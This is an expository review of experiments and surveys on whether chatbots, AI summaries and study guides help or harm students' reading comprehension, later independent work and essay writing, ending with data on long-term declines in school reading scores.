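Students who upload a paper to a chatbot can still read the paper itself. Several experiments have reproduced this situation by giving people both a text and an AI assistant. Some found that people learned less with the assistant, while others found no clear difference. Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers compared the assistant with and in whether it could do the whole task for the student.

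### A chatbot compared with taking notes

Between March and July 2024, Kreijkes and colleagues recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven English schools, and included 344 in the analysis. Each pupil studied two history passages, one about apartheid and one about the Cuban Missile Crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. They all studied one passage with only a chatbot to help. For the other passage, 184 pupils took notes instead, and 160 had both the chatbot and a notepad. The researchers asked the pupils to understand and learn the passages, but didn't tell them they would be tested three days later.

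The table gives the average scores. In the free recall task, pupils wrote down everything they could remember.

| | Inferential comprehension (out of 12) | Literal comprehension (out of 20) | Free recall (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, chatbot | 4.00 | 8.83 | 4.32 |
| First group, notes | 4.89 | 10.80 | 5.36 |
| Second group, chatbot | 3.80 | 8.95 | 4.32 |
| Second group, chatbot and notes | 4.11 | 9.68 | 4.20 |

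Students who took notes did better on all three measures than students who used the chatbot. Students who did both had a much smaller advantage over those who used only the chatbot (d = 0.14 for inferential comprehension, against 0.38 for notes alone), and showed no detectable difference in free recall.

Copying may explain why combining note-taking with the chatbot helped so little. For about a quarter of the pupils who had both tools, more than 70 per cent of the three-word sequences in their notes matched the chatbot's answers, and for one in six the overlap was above 90 per cent. These pupils had done little of the selecting and rewording that makes note-taking useful. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that students question the chatbot first and then take notes without it, which would be easy to do with a research paper.

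### What the pupils preferred and what they asked

In the group that tried both methods, 42 per cent of pupils preferred the chatbot and 27 per cent preferred taking notes. They found the chatbot easier and more enjoyable, and thought it had helped them more to understand and learn the passage, although they learned less with it. In the other group, half preferred having both the chatbot and notes, and only 16 per cent preferred the chatbot alone. Half of the reasons this 16 per cent gave were that the chatbot did the work for them.

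About 46 per cent of the pupils' 4,929 prompts asked the chatbot for more detail or background, such as why it had taken so long to free Nelson Mandela. Only 15 per cent asked it to condense the passage, half the share of summary requests in Fu and colleagues' logs from a university course. This makes sense, since the passage was only 385 words long. Another 12 per cent asked for definitions or simpler wording, and a tenth were off-topic. Six prompts questioned whether the chatbot was trustworthy.

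The test covered only the passage, so a pupil who spent ten minutes finding out about Mandela's life may have learned a lot that the scores didn't measure. Kreijkes and colleagues raise this possibility. Such learning would do less to make up for a low score in a course where students have to understand a particular paper.

### The missing reading-only group

This experiment had no group of pupils who only read a passage, so it cannot show that the chatbot harmed anyone's reading. The chatbot users scored 4.00 out of 12 on the inferential questions. Pupils who only read might have scored 3.5, which would mean that the chatbot helped and note-taking helped more, or 4.5, which would mean that the chatbot did harm.

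Kreijkes and colleagues left out a reading-only group because they could not recruit the 600 pupils they had hoped for, a third task would have tired the pupils, and they expected almost any activity to beat passive reading. They accept that the group would have been useful. Only about half of the pupils said they often or always took notes when they studied a text, so for many of them the realistic alternative to the chatbot was just reading.

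The chatbot also ran on GPT-3.5 turbo, an early model, and the passages suited the pupils' age. A few pupils said they didn't know what to ask. A second-year student facing an unfamiliar methods section would know what to ask, and might gain more from asking.

### Study guides compared with rereading

Klopukh compared AI help with rereading the text, which is easier than taking notes. The 273 Maryland undergraduates had five minutes to read each of six passages of about 900 words, on topics in the natural and social sciences, and then another five minutes with each. One group reread the passages. A second group had a ChatGPT study guide, which outlined the main points, beside each passage. The third group had the same guide with 20 blanks to fill in from drop-down menus. In the same session, everyone answered 13 multiple-choice questions per passage, eight about details and five that required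 inferences.

The groups did not clearly differ on either kind of question. The guides left out the answers to four of the detail questions on each passage. Students with a guide did only slightly worse on those questions than students who had reread, and the difference could easily be chance. Klopukh's students had already read the passage and still had it in front of them, whereas the people who read only a summary in Etkin and colleagues' experiment had little chance to make up for what it omitted. An incomplete summary therefore seems to do much less damage when the student also reads the text.

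The experiment didn't test the guides as previews, since nobody saw one before reading. It also can't show whether the guides would have raised or lowered students' scores on a test several days later.

### How well readers judge their own understanding

Klopukh also measured metacomprehension by asking students to predict their test scores after the first reading and again after the second five minutes. The table shows how much they overestimated their scores.

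| | After first reading | After second study period |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 5 points | 11 points |
| Plain study guide | 8 points | 15 points |
| Guide with blanks | 6 points | 6 points |

Students became more overconfident after rereading and after studying the plain guide, with no convincing difference between the two groups. Seeing familiar material again seems to have misled them, whether or not AI was involved. Filling in blanks prevented the increase in overconfidence, perhaps because it showed students what they couldn't remember. That fits Anderson and Thiede's finding that people judge their understanding more accurately after summarising a text from memory.

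This result complicates Bradford's argument that reading papers shows students how little they know, because rereading the original text made these students more overconfident. But the passages were much easier than papers, and a reader who often gets stuck has more reason to doubt their own understanding.

A student might also make predictions that are realistic on average but be unable to tell which passages they know best, and so revise the wrong ones. None of the three methods improved this ability, although students who filled in blanks ended up somewhat better at it than those who reread. They also did better on questions that matched the blanks. But students enjoyed the plain guide more than the one with blanks, so they may not choose the more useful version.

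Evidence from other subjects also suggests that students can overrate what they have learned with a chatbot. Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* describes experiments in which students learning to program with a language model rated their skills more highly than their graded work justified. *The impact of artificial intelligence on students’ metacognition* (Ji and Tan, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how AI affects students' awareness and control of their own thinking. All nine studies of tools designed for learning reported benefits. The 13 studies of general-purpose AI, mostly ChatGPT, had more mixed results, and three reported only negative findings. In one of those three, students' judgements of their work had little to do with its quality.

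The benefits of general chatbots were clearest when teachers trained students or gave them prompts for a specific task. But many of the 22 studies relied on what students said about their own thinking, which is weak evidence of whether they judge themselves accurately.

### AI notes in the margin

Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, tested whether it matters how much of the work readers leave to AI. They ran three online experiments with 26, 30 and 32 people. Participants read texts of about 500 words and made or requested three notes on each. Two hours later, they had 60 seconds to answer six multiple-choice questions on each text without looking at it.

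The third experiment is the most relevant. Each person read six texts and used a different kind of note for each:

- an AI summary of a section they had selected
- an AI summary with blanks to fill in
- an AI answer to their own question
- their own answer to an AI question
- their own note, with AI feedback
- their own note, without AI

The median score was 4 out of 6 after AI summaries and 5 after each of the other five methods. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = .054). Participants rated writing notes as far more work than receiving summaries, with median effort ratings of 62.5 and 10 out of 100. Participants liked the summaries with blanks best and writing unaided notes least.

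Joshi and Vogel had expected the more demanding methods to improve comprehension. To find out why they hadn't, they ran further experiments with a 24-hour delay, and with graduate-level texts and 12-point tests from Guidroz and colleagues' study, but again found no significant differences. They conclude that AI summaries may harm comprehension less than people assume.

That may be right, but 32 people are too few to establish it. By a standard calculation, an experiment of this size has an almost 50% chance of missing an effect as large as the one Kreijkes and colleagues found for inferential questions. The summaries also did worst, as critics of AI summaries would predict. And participants had to choose which sections to summarise, which gave them a reason to read the text. One person in the second experiment said that a button to summarise everything at once would discourage reading, although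 the test found no difference in comprehension between that button and selecting sections by hand.

### When the assistant is no longer there

None of these experiments tested whether people could read something new without help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) came closer in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 201 US adults online and analysed the results of the 168 who passed an attention check and an easy first question. Half of them answered five reading questions from SAT practice materials with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The others had general test-taking tips in the sidebar instead. The researchers then removed both sidebars and gave everyone the same three new questions.

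People who had used AI solved 76 per cent of these questions, compared with 89 per cent for the others (d = 0.42). They also skipped 8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the others. A question counted as skipped if someone answered it in under five seconds, which is too little time to read the text.

If skipped questions count as unsolved, the AI group solved about 83 per cent of the questions they attempted and the other group about 90 per cent, so skipping accounts for roughly half of the 13-point gap. Participants earned a flat fee of $3.40, and a student whose grade depended on the answers might have tried harder.

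Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers start to expect tasks to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than it did before. This would help explain how occasional AI use could become a habit. But the session lasted only about 13 minutes, and participants took the test immediately after losing access to the AI. It isn't known whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over a term.

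The participants could also ask for the answers, not only for summaries or explanations. Their experience was more like that of a student who pastes an essay question into a chatbot than one who asks it to explain a paper's results.

### Hints and answers

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues report an experiment with fractions. One group solved three easy problems without help, had GPT-5 for the next 11, and lost access to it for the last three. Another group worked without AI throughout. The analysis covered 585 people, and those with AI also reported how they had used it.

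| Group | Last three problems solved | Change from the first three |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% | −11 points |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 76% | +5 points |
| Had AI but reported not using it | 89% | +11 points |
| Had no AI | 77% | +1 point |

Most people with access to AI (61 per cent) asked it mainly for answers, and their performance declined. Those who asked for hints did not decline and did about as well as people who had no AI, which seems encouraging for using AI as a support.

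But people chose how to use the assistant, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not be causal. People who ignored the AI (third row) worked in much the same way as people who never had it, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems. The people who asked for hints may also have been more able or more determined than those who asked for answers.

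### Two classroom trials in Tokyo

*Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* reports two randomised trials at Komazawa University in which some students could use Google's chatbot during a learning activity and others could not. Fourteen days later, all the students did a task on the same topic without AI, the longest delay in any of these studies.

In the first trial, in December 2023, 50 students wrote essays. Two weeks later, those who had used the chatbot scored 6.50 on average and the others 6.23. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a 1.6-point benefit to a 1.1-point loss, so the trial found no harm but can't rule out moderate harm. In the second trial, in July 2024, 65 students learned to create references. The chatbot users scored 5.98 and the others 7.54, a very large difference (d = 1.30).

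The researchers suggest that the results differed because references follow strict rules and essays don't. The rules are tedious to learn and easy to leave to a chatbot. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the trials also took place at different times with different students. Neither trial tested reading. For students who read papers, the closest parallel to creating references may be learning what p values and control groups are for, since students who always have a chatbot interpret them get no practice.

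### The Stanford review

Combining the results of these many small experiments would help, but existing attempts are unreliable. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 had reached positive conclusions, and peer reviewers had missed the flaws. Klopukh notes that a meta-analysis of 51 studies on ChatGPT's effects on learning includes some with only nine people in each group.

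*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for the AI Hub for Education, found strong evidence of cause and effect in 52 of the 1,686 papers in its collection. Of those 52, 42 were about students' use of AI. Many of the excluded papers never set out to test cause and effect. But among the 868 papers in the latest update, 201 were experiments or similar studies, and only 32 of those met the reviewers' standard.

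The reviewers conclude that students tend to learn more when AI helps them understand unfamiliar material than when it does their work for them, although neither use helps consistently. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an Education Week article about the review, likewise emphasises that almost all of the promising uses came with caveats.

Some of the favourable studies gave students something to read. US high school students who used an interactive AI tool did better than those with a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, college students who studied with a chatbot scored higher on a test taken without AI. By contrast, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI to prepare a presentation finished sooner but did worse on a surprise test. Walker and colleagues also found that students often enjoy studying with AI more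 but don't learn more, as with Klopukh's study guides.

An AI summary could fit either of the review's two categories, depending on whether the student wants help understanding a difficult paper or only evidence of having done the reading.

The review has limits as evidence about reading papers. It is about schools, although most of the new studies involved university students or other adults, and they measured science and computing more often than reading. A language model did the first screening and may have missed relevant studies. The longest follow-ups that showed lasting gains took place only a week after the lesson.

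### Why the results conflict

The table compares the main experiments. "Same" means that the test covered material people had already studied, and "new" that it did not.

| Experiment | AI compared with | Test without AI | Result for AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Taking notes | Same passages, after three days | Lower scores |
| Klopukh | Rereading | Same passages, in the same session | No clear difference |
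| Joshi and Vogel | Writing notes | Same texts, after two hours | No significant difference |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Working alone | New questions, at once | Lower scores, more skipping |
| Komazawa, essays | Working alone | Same topic, after 14 days | No significant difference |
| Komazawa, references | Working alone | Same topic, after 14 days | Much lower scores |

Several of these results could differ because the experiments used different comparison groups. Pupils learned less with a chatbot than by taking notes, while undergraduates learned about as much with a study guide as by rereading. In Etkin and colleagues' experiment, people who had the passage and a chatbot did about as well as people who had only the passage. All three results make sense if an assistant adds little to reading the text, while taking notes adds something. An assistant would then harm learning mainly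 when it replaces a better way to study.

The margin-notes experiments fit this account less well, since writing notes had no clear advantage in them. This may be because the experiments were small. Participants also wrote only three notes on each text, whereas the English pupils had at least ten minutes to take as many as they liked.

It also matters whether AI can do what the test will measure. GPT-5 could answer the SAT questions, and Google's chatbot could create the references, so people could skip the practice. The English pupils and the Maryland undergraduates didn't know what the test would ask, so they still had to learn the passages to do well. A chatbot can write a paragraph on an assigned paper's findings, but a student who has to defend an opinion of the paper in a seminar still has to understand the argument, even if the chatbot helps with preparation.

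The delay before the test explains less. Tests given immediately and tests given two weeks later both showed harm in some cases and no clear difference in others. In Klopukh's experiment, though, the guide with blanks might have done better in a later test, because students who test themselves usually take several days to overtake students who reread.

Only Liu and colleagues tested people on texts they had not already studied, so their experiment comes closest to testing whether a student can read the next paper unaided. Five questions with an assistant are too few to have weakened anyone's ability to read, so people more likely scored lower because they made less effort. That effect might wear off overnight, or it might return every time a student who is used to summaries opens a paper without one. To find out, an experiment would have to follow students for at least a term.

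## What happens to students' writing

Students usually read papers because they have to write about them, and the writing is often all that a teacher sees. When a chatbot has written part of an essay, the mark may have little to do with what the student learned. In Ju's pilot, the AI-written summaries earned higher marks than the unaided ones, but the people who submitted them understood the passages less well. To find out how AI affects students as writers, researchers therefore also have to look at what students write later without it.

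### Student essays since ChatGPT

The easiest change to detect is in vocabulary. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), Mak and Walasek found that eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "crucial", "delve" and "pivotal", became much more common in student reports between 2023 and 2024. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025), a study of essays from large online courses, reports that "delve" and "foster" were about ten times as common a year or more after ChatGPT's release as before it.

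The words within each of these essays also became less varied. The average type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words, fell from 0.617 to 0.577. In a 200-word essay, that would mean about 115 different words instead of 123. But the ratio tends to fall as essays get longer, because writers keep reusing words such as "the", so a change in length could explain part of the drop.

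Newer models may have the opposite effect. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) compared essays that English learners wrote with help from older models and from newer ones, using a measure of vocabulary that depends much less on essay length. Students with newer models used more varied words, but the difference was largest among the top third of students and shrank as scores fell. Weaker students tend to rely on the models more, so they may benefit less from them.

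Essay marks may hardly change. *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026) compared students with no access, limited access and unlimited access to a language model, and found similar marks in all three groups. However, the experiment was so small that it could have detected only very large effects on marks. Essays written with unlimited access resembled the model's own answers slightly more than essays written with limited access, but the difference could easily be chance.

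An essay's vocabulary is also a poor guide to how closely the student read the paper. A student who read it closely might have a chatbot polish the essay, which could add words like "delve", while a student who read only the AI summary might write the whole essay without help.

### Writing with AI, then without it

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, reports an experiment that measured both kinds of writing. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective US college, each studied one of three topics that most of them knew little about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an analytical essay of about 500 words. Everyone had an introductory text and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use any AI tool, and received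 a ChatGPT account that ran GPT-4o.

The students then took a five-question test without any help. About a week later, 204 of them came back for a ten-question test and a 20-minute essay on a different question about the same topic. This time nobody could use AI, notes or the internet. Three or four people with postgraduate degrees marked each essay out of 10 without knowing which group the student was in, and Contractor and Reyes averaged these marks with a language model's.

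| | Average without AI access | Difference with AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | 56.3% | +6.7 points |
| Test a week later | 49.5% | +5.1 points |
| First essay, overall quality | 6.19 | +0.25 |
| Essay a week later, overall quality | 5.08 | +0.31 |
| Essay a week later, style and clarity | 5.81 | +0.41 |
| Essay a week later, relevance to the question | 6.07 | +0.41 |

Both differences in test scores were statistically significant and equal to 0.27 standard deviations (SD). The later one is smaller in points but the same in SD because students' scores varied less on the longer test, with an SD of about 19 points instead of 25.

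The first essays are hard to interpret because they mix the students' writing with the chatbot's. Detection software classified about 25 per cent of the text from students with AI access as AI-generated, compared with 13 per cent from students without it. Some students without access may have broken the rules, but the software can also make mistakes, and some students naturally write in a style similar to a chatbot's. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence that people who encounter a lot of AI-generated language begin to sound like it. If so, a student who reads many AI summaries could start using words such as "delve" without copying anything.

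The second essays are better evidence of what the students had learned. Contractor and Reyes conclude that AI access improved higher-order skills such as analysis, but their results don't fully support this. Overall quality did not improve significantly. Of the five aspects of quality they measured, only style (p = .016) and relevance (p = .041) improved significantly, and making five comparisons increases the chance that one or two will look significant by luck. Neither result would remain significant after a simple correction, which would require p to be below .01.

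Still, all five aspects improved at least slightly, and the test scores also rose. The 95 per cent confidence interval for overall quality runs from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of about 0.7, so AI access is unlikely to have done much harm to students' later writing and may have helped a little.

This result is better for AI than critics of offloading might expect, perhaps partly because of how students used their time. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI access spent a smaller share of that time writing (48 per cent, compared with 53) and a larger share reading and searching (49 per cent, compared with 44). The chatbot seems to have saved them some drafting time, which they spent on the topic. They also enjoyed the task more.

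Contractor and Reyes point out that students may not do the same outside a laboratory, where they have more appealing ways to spend the time they save. Their experiment measured how much students learned in a fixed period, but many of the British undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey used AI to save time.

The benefit also varied with students' prior academic results. AI access raised scores on the first test by about 0.05 SD among students in the bottom quarter for grades or admissions test results, but by 0.40 SD among those in the third quarter for admissions tests. This counts against the argument that weak students gain most from AI help, but each quarter contained only about 50 students, and few Middlebury students are weak readers by national standards.

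Cheating may account for some of the improvement on the first test. Judging by what supervisors saw and what students admitted, about 5 per cent of students without AI access broke the test rules, and the rate was 12.6 percentage points higher among students with access. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the cheating explains at most a third of the gain.

On average, students with access to AI thought it had raised their later test score by 3.8 points, close to the actual 5.1. Those without access thought it would have added 25 points. Students who have never tried learning a topic with a chatbot may therefore expect far too much from it.

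### Explanations and drafts

About two-thirds of the students with access used the ChatGPT account. Contractor and Reyes used a language model to sort these students by their chat logs. Forty-nine per cent had the chatbot work with them, mostly by explaining concepts, and 32 per cent had it do the work for them, mostly by drafting or editing text. Another 8 per cent did both, and the rest only had off-topic conversations. The next table compares the students who asked for explanations and those who asked for drafts with the group that had no AI access. The figures are in standard deviations, and students who did both count in both columns.

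| | Asked for explanations | Asked for drafts |
|---|---|---|
| First test | +0.44 | +0.33 |
| First essay, overall quality | +0.05 | +0.54 |
| Test a week later | +0.29 | +0.19 |
| Essay a week later, overall quality | +0.22 | +0.02 |

The students who asked AI for drafts wrote the best first essays, but a week later their essays were no better than those of students who had never had access to AI. The students who asked for explanations gained almost nothing on the first essay but seem to have kept more of what they learned.

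This pattern fits the Stanford review by Walker and colleagues, but the evidence for it is weak. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. They also spent more time reading and searching than those who asked for drafts. None of the four figures from a week later is statistically significant. The gap of 0.20 SD between the two groups' later essays is about the size of the standard errors (0.18 and 0.24), so it could easily be due to chance. Even the students who asked for drafts did no worse a week later than those without AI.

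Other researchers have found both harm and benefit. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary schools by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI raised homework marks but lowered exam results. The losses were concentrated among pupils who finished their homework unusually quickly and got high marks for it, which suggests that they had AI do it for them. By contrast, Lira and colleagues found that people who had used AI wrote cover letters that were 0.41 SD better in a test 24 hours later. People can learn the formula for a cover letter from a good example, but to write an essay about a paper they also have to understand the paper.

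The Middlebury experiment is a good test of chatbots as study aids, but it provides little evidence about AI summaries. Only 17 per cent of the students with access, about 18 people, asked for a summary of a reading. The set text was only about 1,300 words long, so students had little reason to ask for one. A student with a 20-page paper would be much more likely to do so.

The essay questions also differed from the questions students get about papers. One asked them to analyse the technical, economic and political barriers to carbon capture and decide which was the most serious. Answering it required some thought, but students didn't have to judge whether a particular study supported its conclusions. An equivalent question about the amber glasses would ask how light affects sleep, and a student could answer it well without knowing about the wrist monitors.

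### The brain activity study

A much smaller experiment on essay writing has had far more publicity. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your brain on chatgpt*, used scalp electrodes (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. A third used a language model, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. After three sessions, 18 people from the language-model and no-tools groups returned for a fourth, in which they swapped conditions.

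The researchers reported that people who used the language model had weaker connections between brain regions, felt less ownership of their essays and were worse at quoting from them. Some of these differences remained when they wrote without the model in the fourth session. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt". Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

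In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study design needed about 159 participants. They also note that Kosmyna and colleagues contradict themselves about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session, and that weaker brain connectivity can reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy instead of less thinking. Reciting a sentence from an essay is also a poor test of whether the writer understood the subject. People who had used a search engine could quote from their essays as well as people who had used no tools, so outside aids did not all have the same effect.

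People who let a chatbot write their essay will find it harder to quote from that essay, and the quoting test may have measured only this. The study did not test reading, so it isn't evidence that AI summaries harm students' understanding of papers.

### Advice written after an AI answer

A student writing a literature review has to combine several sources, which a chatbot can also do. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, tested what happens when people leave this work to AI. Its seven experiments had 10,462 participants in total. Most researched an everyday topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, with either a language model or an ordinary Google search, and then wrote advice for a friend.

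Melumad and Yun used several measures of how deeply people had learned. Participants reported how much they had learned and how much thought they had put into their advice. The researchers also measured how long the advice was, how many facts it mentioned and how closely it resembled other people's. For one experiment, they recruited 1,501 people, who rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research.

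According to the press release that Price (2025) reproduced in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, people who had used a language model wrote advice that was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like everyone else's. Readers found this advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

One of the experiments, described earlier, gave everyone the same search results, which makes it less likely that people learned more deeply with Google simply because it led them to a wider range of information. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes another experiment in which everyone used Google, but some people saw the normal results and others saw AI Overview, Google's AI-written answer. People again learned less deeply from the AI answer.

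PsyPost points out that participants were paid the same however good their advice was, which makes the advice an even weaker measure of what they knew. Many were advising an imaginary friend, although the results were similar in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants personally.

People's reports of their own learning aren't a reliable substitute for a test either. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who had studied in traditional ways. The English pupils in Kreijkes and colleagues' experiment also overrated the chatbot. Melumad and Yun's participants, however, said they had learned less with AI. Their reports are a little more convincing because people seem more inclined to give a chatbot too much credit than too little.

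Divekar, Guerra and Gonzalez (2025) also compared language models with web search. People had richer exchanges with the language model but did not learn more overall. The experiment had only 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Melumad and Yun found that AI made people's writing less substantial and more alike. Contractor and Reyes found no increase in similarity, and slightly better writing a week later. The most likely reason for the difference is how long people spent on the task. In most of Melumad and Yun's experiments, people could stop researching whenever they liked, and those with a language model stopped sooner. Contractor and Reyes's students, at Middlebury, had a fixed session with nothing else to do, and those with AI spent just as long on the task as those without it.

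The studies also used different material. Every student at Middlebury received the same introductory text, so their essays would probably have been similar anyway. The people who searched Google for gardening advice could each visit different websites. Many Middlebury students also used the chatbot to explain things they were already reading about, whereas most of Melumad and Yun's participants had only the AI's answers to read.

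A student who has a chatbot summarise a paper the night before a seminar is much like the people researching vegetable gardens. They can stop as soon as they feel they know enough, and the summary may give them that feeling within a minute. But a student who spends the evening on the paper with a chatbot's help is closer to the students at Middlebury.

### Links to the sources

Melumad and Yun also tested whether links to sources help, using a version of ChatGPT that added live web links to its answers. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, about 800 people took part, and only about one in four clicked on any link. People who had the links still learned less deeply than those who used an ordinary search.

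Melumad concludes that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to look at the original sources. Most participants didn't follow the links or check the facts. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who was not involved in the research, told Science News Explores, probably correctly, that people don't need to give up language models, because doing either of those things would bring some of the benefits of a web search.

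Mistakes also had few consequences for them, because their advice about vegetables wasn't marked. Students can lose marks for misrepresenting a source in an essay, so they have more reason to click through to the source, although a teacher who doesn't know it may never notice the mistake.

### How students in Toronto used their sources

Interviews at the University of Toronto give some idea of what students do when their marks depend on sources. Between September 2023 and February 2024, Eaton interviewed 35 students who had taken Eaton's first-year writing course (*The AI Reading Conundrum and Its Implications for Pedagogy*, 2024). Thirty-three also joined focus groups, where they gave feedback on a draft essay and planned how to revise it.

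Saving time was the most common reason for using summaries, but the summaries also affected which sources students chose. One student, whom Eaton calls Danny, had an assignment about how people transfer writing skills from one setting to another. Danny had AI summarise each article, looked for words related to transfer and began with the articles that discussed it most. Danny also skimmed the articles without AI. This preview use seems a sensible way to get through a long reading list, but Eaton worries that Danny could miss a useful article that discusses the same idea in different words.

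Valerie used summaries to check whether a paper contained a particular point and, if it did, opened the paper and searched for keywords. This is better than citing the summary, but a student who reads only the passages that match a search may miss the ones that contradict them. In the invented sleep study, someone who wanted evidence for amber lenses could search for "fall asleep faster", find the authors' conclusion, and miss the result from the wrist monitors two sentences earlier. Eaton also worries that students who look only for support for their existing views will miss unexpected connections between sources.

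Alya relied on AI much more. She used ChatGPT to find sources and a summarising tool to condense them. ChatGPT had given her invented sources in the past, so she checked that the new ones existed, but she said "sometimes I won't even look at the source myself". A good library search can easily confirm that a source exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. Teachers also have more trouble spotting a real paper that a student has misrepresented than an invented one.

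Other students used AI to support their reading. Manny found some research articles so hard that they seemed to be in another language, and pasted the hardest parts into ChatGPT for a simpler explanation. Eaton thinks this could help students connect ideas they would otherwise miss because of the jargon, provided they also read the text.

Ria always went back to the original source before using it in an essay, but few of the others mentioned doing this. Yet in the focus groups, several students who used summaries to start exploring a topic or to check their understanding insisted that the writer of the draft should return to the sources. They evidently knew that careful writers do this, but may have found it easier to recommend to someone else than to do themselves.

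The main limit of the interviews is that they can't show whether the summaries made anyone's writing worse, because Eaton did not compare essays students wrote from summaries with essays they wrote from full papers. Some students may also have played down how much they relied on AI, because Eaton had taught them and the university had not yet settled whether such uses counted as misconduct. Eaton often had to ask several follow-up questions to find out whether a student had read a source at all. Reading became a major topic only after the interviews had begun, so the first 23 students answered fewer questions about it than the last 12. The tools have also improved since the interviews.

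Many students used sources superficially long before chatbots. Eaton cites a 2013 study by Jamieson and Howard, who found that most citations in students' papers came from the first two pages of the source. In a research paper, those pages usually contain the abstract and introduction but few of the results. For many students, then, an AI summary may replace a glance at the introduction rather than a careful reading of the whole paper, and it will at least tell them what the researchers found.

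## Whether students' reading has declined over the years, and how much is due to chatbots

Teachers complained about students' reading long before chatbots. Manarin's *Student Choice in Reading Strategies* cites a 2006 complaint that students can't or won't do their course reading. But 78 per cent of the students Manarin surveyed gave a 4 or 5 to the statement "I am good at reading". Horning (2013) argued that students were reading all the time, but mostly "tiny snippets" such as tweets and Facebook updates, which didn't prepare them for long texts.

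Many teachers were already unhappy with students' reading, but their complaints can't show that it got worse, because they don't include a comparison with an earlier group of students on the same task.

### English students and *Bleak House*

In the best-known study of how well university students read before ChatGPT, researchers tested the students in 2015 but didn't publish the results until 2024, so the study is easy to mistake for evidence about chatbots. Wexler's *Struggles with 'Bleak House'* describes how 85 English majors at two regional universities in Kansas read the first seven paragraphs of Charles Dickens's novel aloud, a sentence or two at a time, and put them into plain English. Each student had 20 minutes alone with a researcher and could look up words on a phone.

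Only four of the 85 students (5 per cent) understood the passage in detail. Another 38 per cent were "competent" readers who understood about half of it, and 58 per cent were "problematic" readers who soon got lost. One problematic reader thought a lawyer "with great whiskers" was a cat. Most problematic readers guessed what unfamiliar words meant instead of looking them up, and usually guessed wrong.

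All the problematic readers were nevertheless confident that they could read the rest of the novel, which is about 900 pages long. They planned to skim it and rely on SparkNotes, a website of study guides, and several said they had already got through Jane Austen and Shakespeare that way. Seven years before ChatGPT, then, students were already using summaries in place of full reading, much as some now use chatbots, and they showed the same overconfidence that worries critics of AI summaries.

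The study has no earlier group for comparison, so it can't show a decline either. Dickens is also hard for different reasons than a research paper. In the novel's opening, he assumes that readers know about the English courts of the time, and most of these students couldn't name more than one British or American author or work from the nineteenth century.

### Reading scores at school

School tests measure change better because they give similar questions to new pupils every few years. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests pupils in twelfth grade, the last year of school. Their average reading score was 10 points lower in 2024 than in 1992, on a scale of 0 to 500, according to NAEP's *Lower average reading score in 2024 reflected in score declines*. Seven of those points were lost by 2019, before chatbots that could summarise a text were available.

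Weaker readers account for most of the fall. Scores dropped by 24 points at the 10th percentile (the level that only a tenth of pupils score below), by 2 points at the 75th, and not at all at the 90th. Many of the strongest readers go on to university, so the average drop is probably larger than any drop among students who have to read research papers.

More recent results come from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), a test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD (2026) reports that average reading scores in its member countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, equivalent to about a year and a half of learning. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026) reports that these scores had peaked in 2012.

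*Insights and Interpretations*, an OECD brochure (Schleicher, 2026), puts the drop in reading scores between 2022 and 2025 at 14 points, about half of the 28-point fall. Scores fell by about 2 points a year before 2022 and nearly 5 a year afterwards. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the timing is consistent with chatbots contributing to the faster decline.

Chatbots explain the differences between countries less well. Schleicher's table of results shows no change in the United Kingdom's reading score since 2022, while Ireland's fell by 16 points, Latvia's fell by 45 and Türkiye's rose by 16. Teenagers in all four countries could use chatbots. The UK's score might have risen without them, but something other than access must explain most of the difference between the changes in the UK and Ireland.

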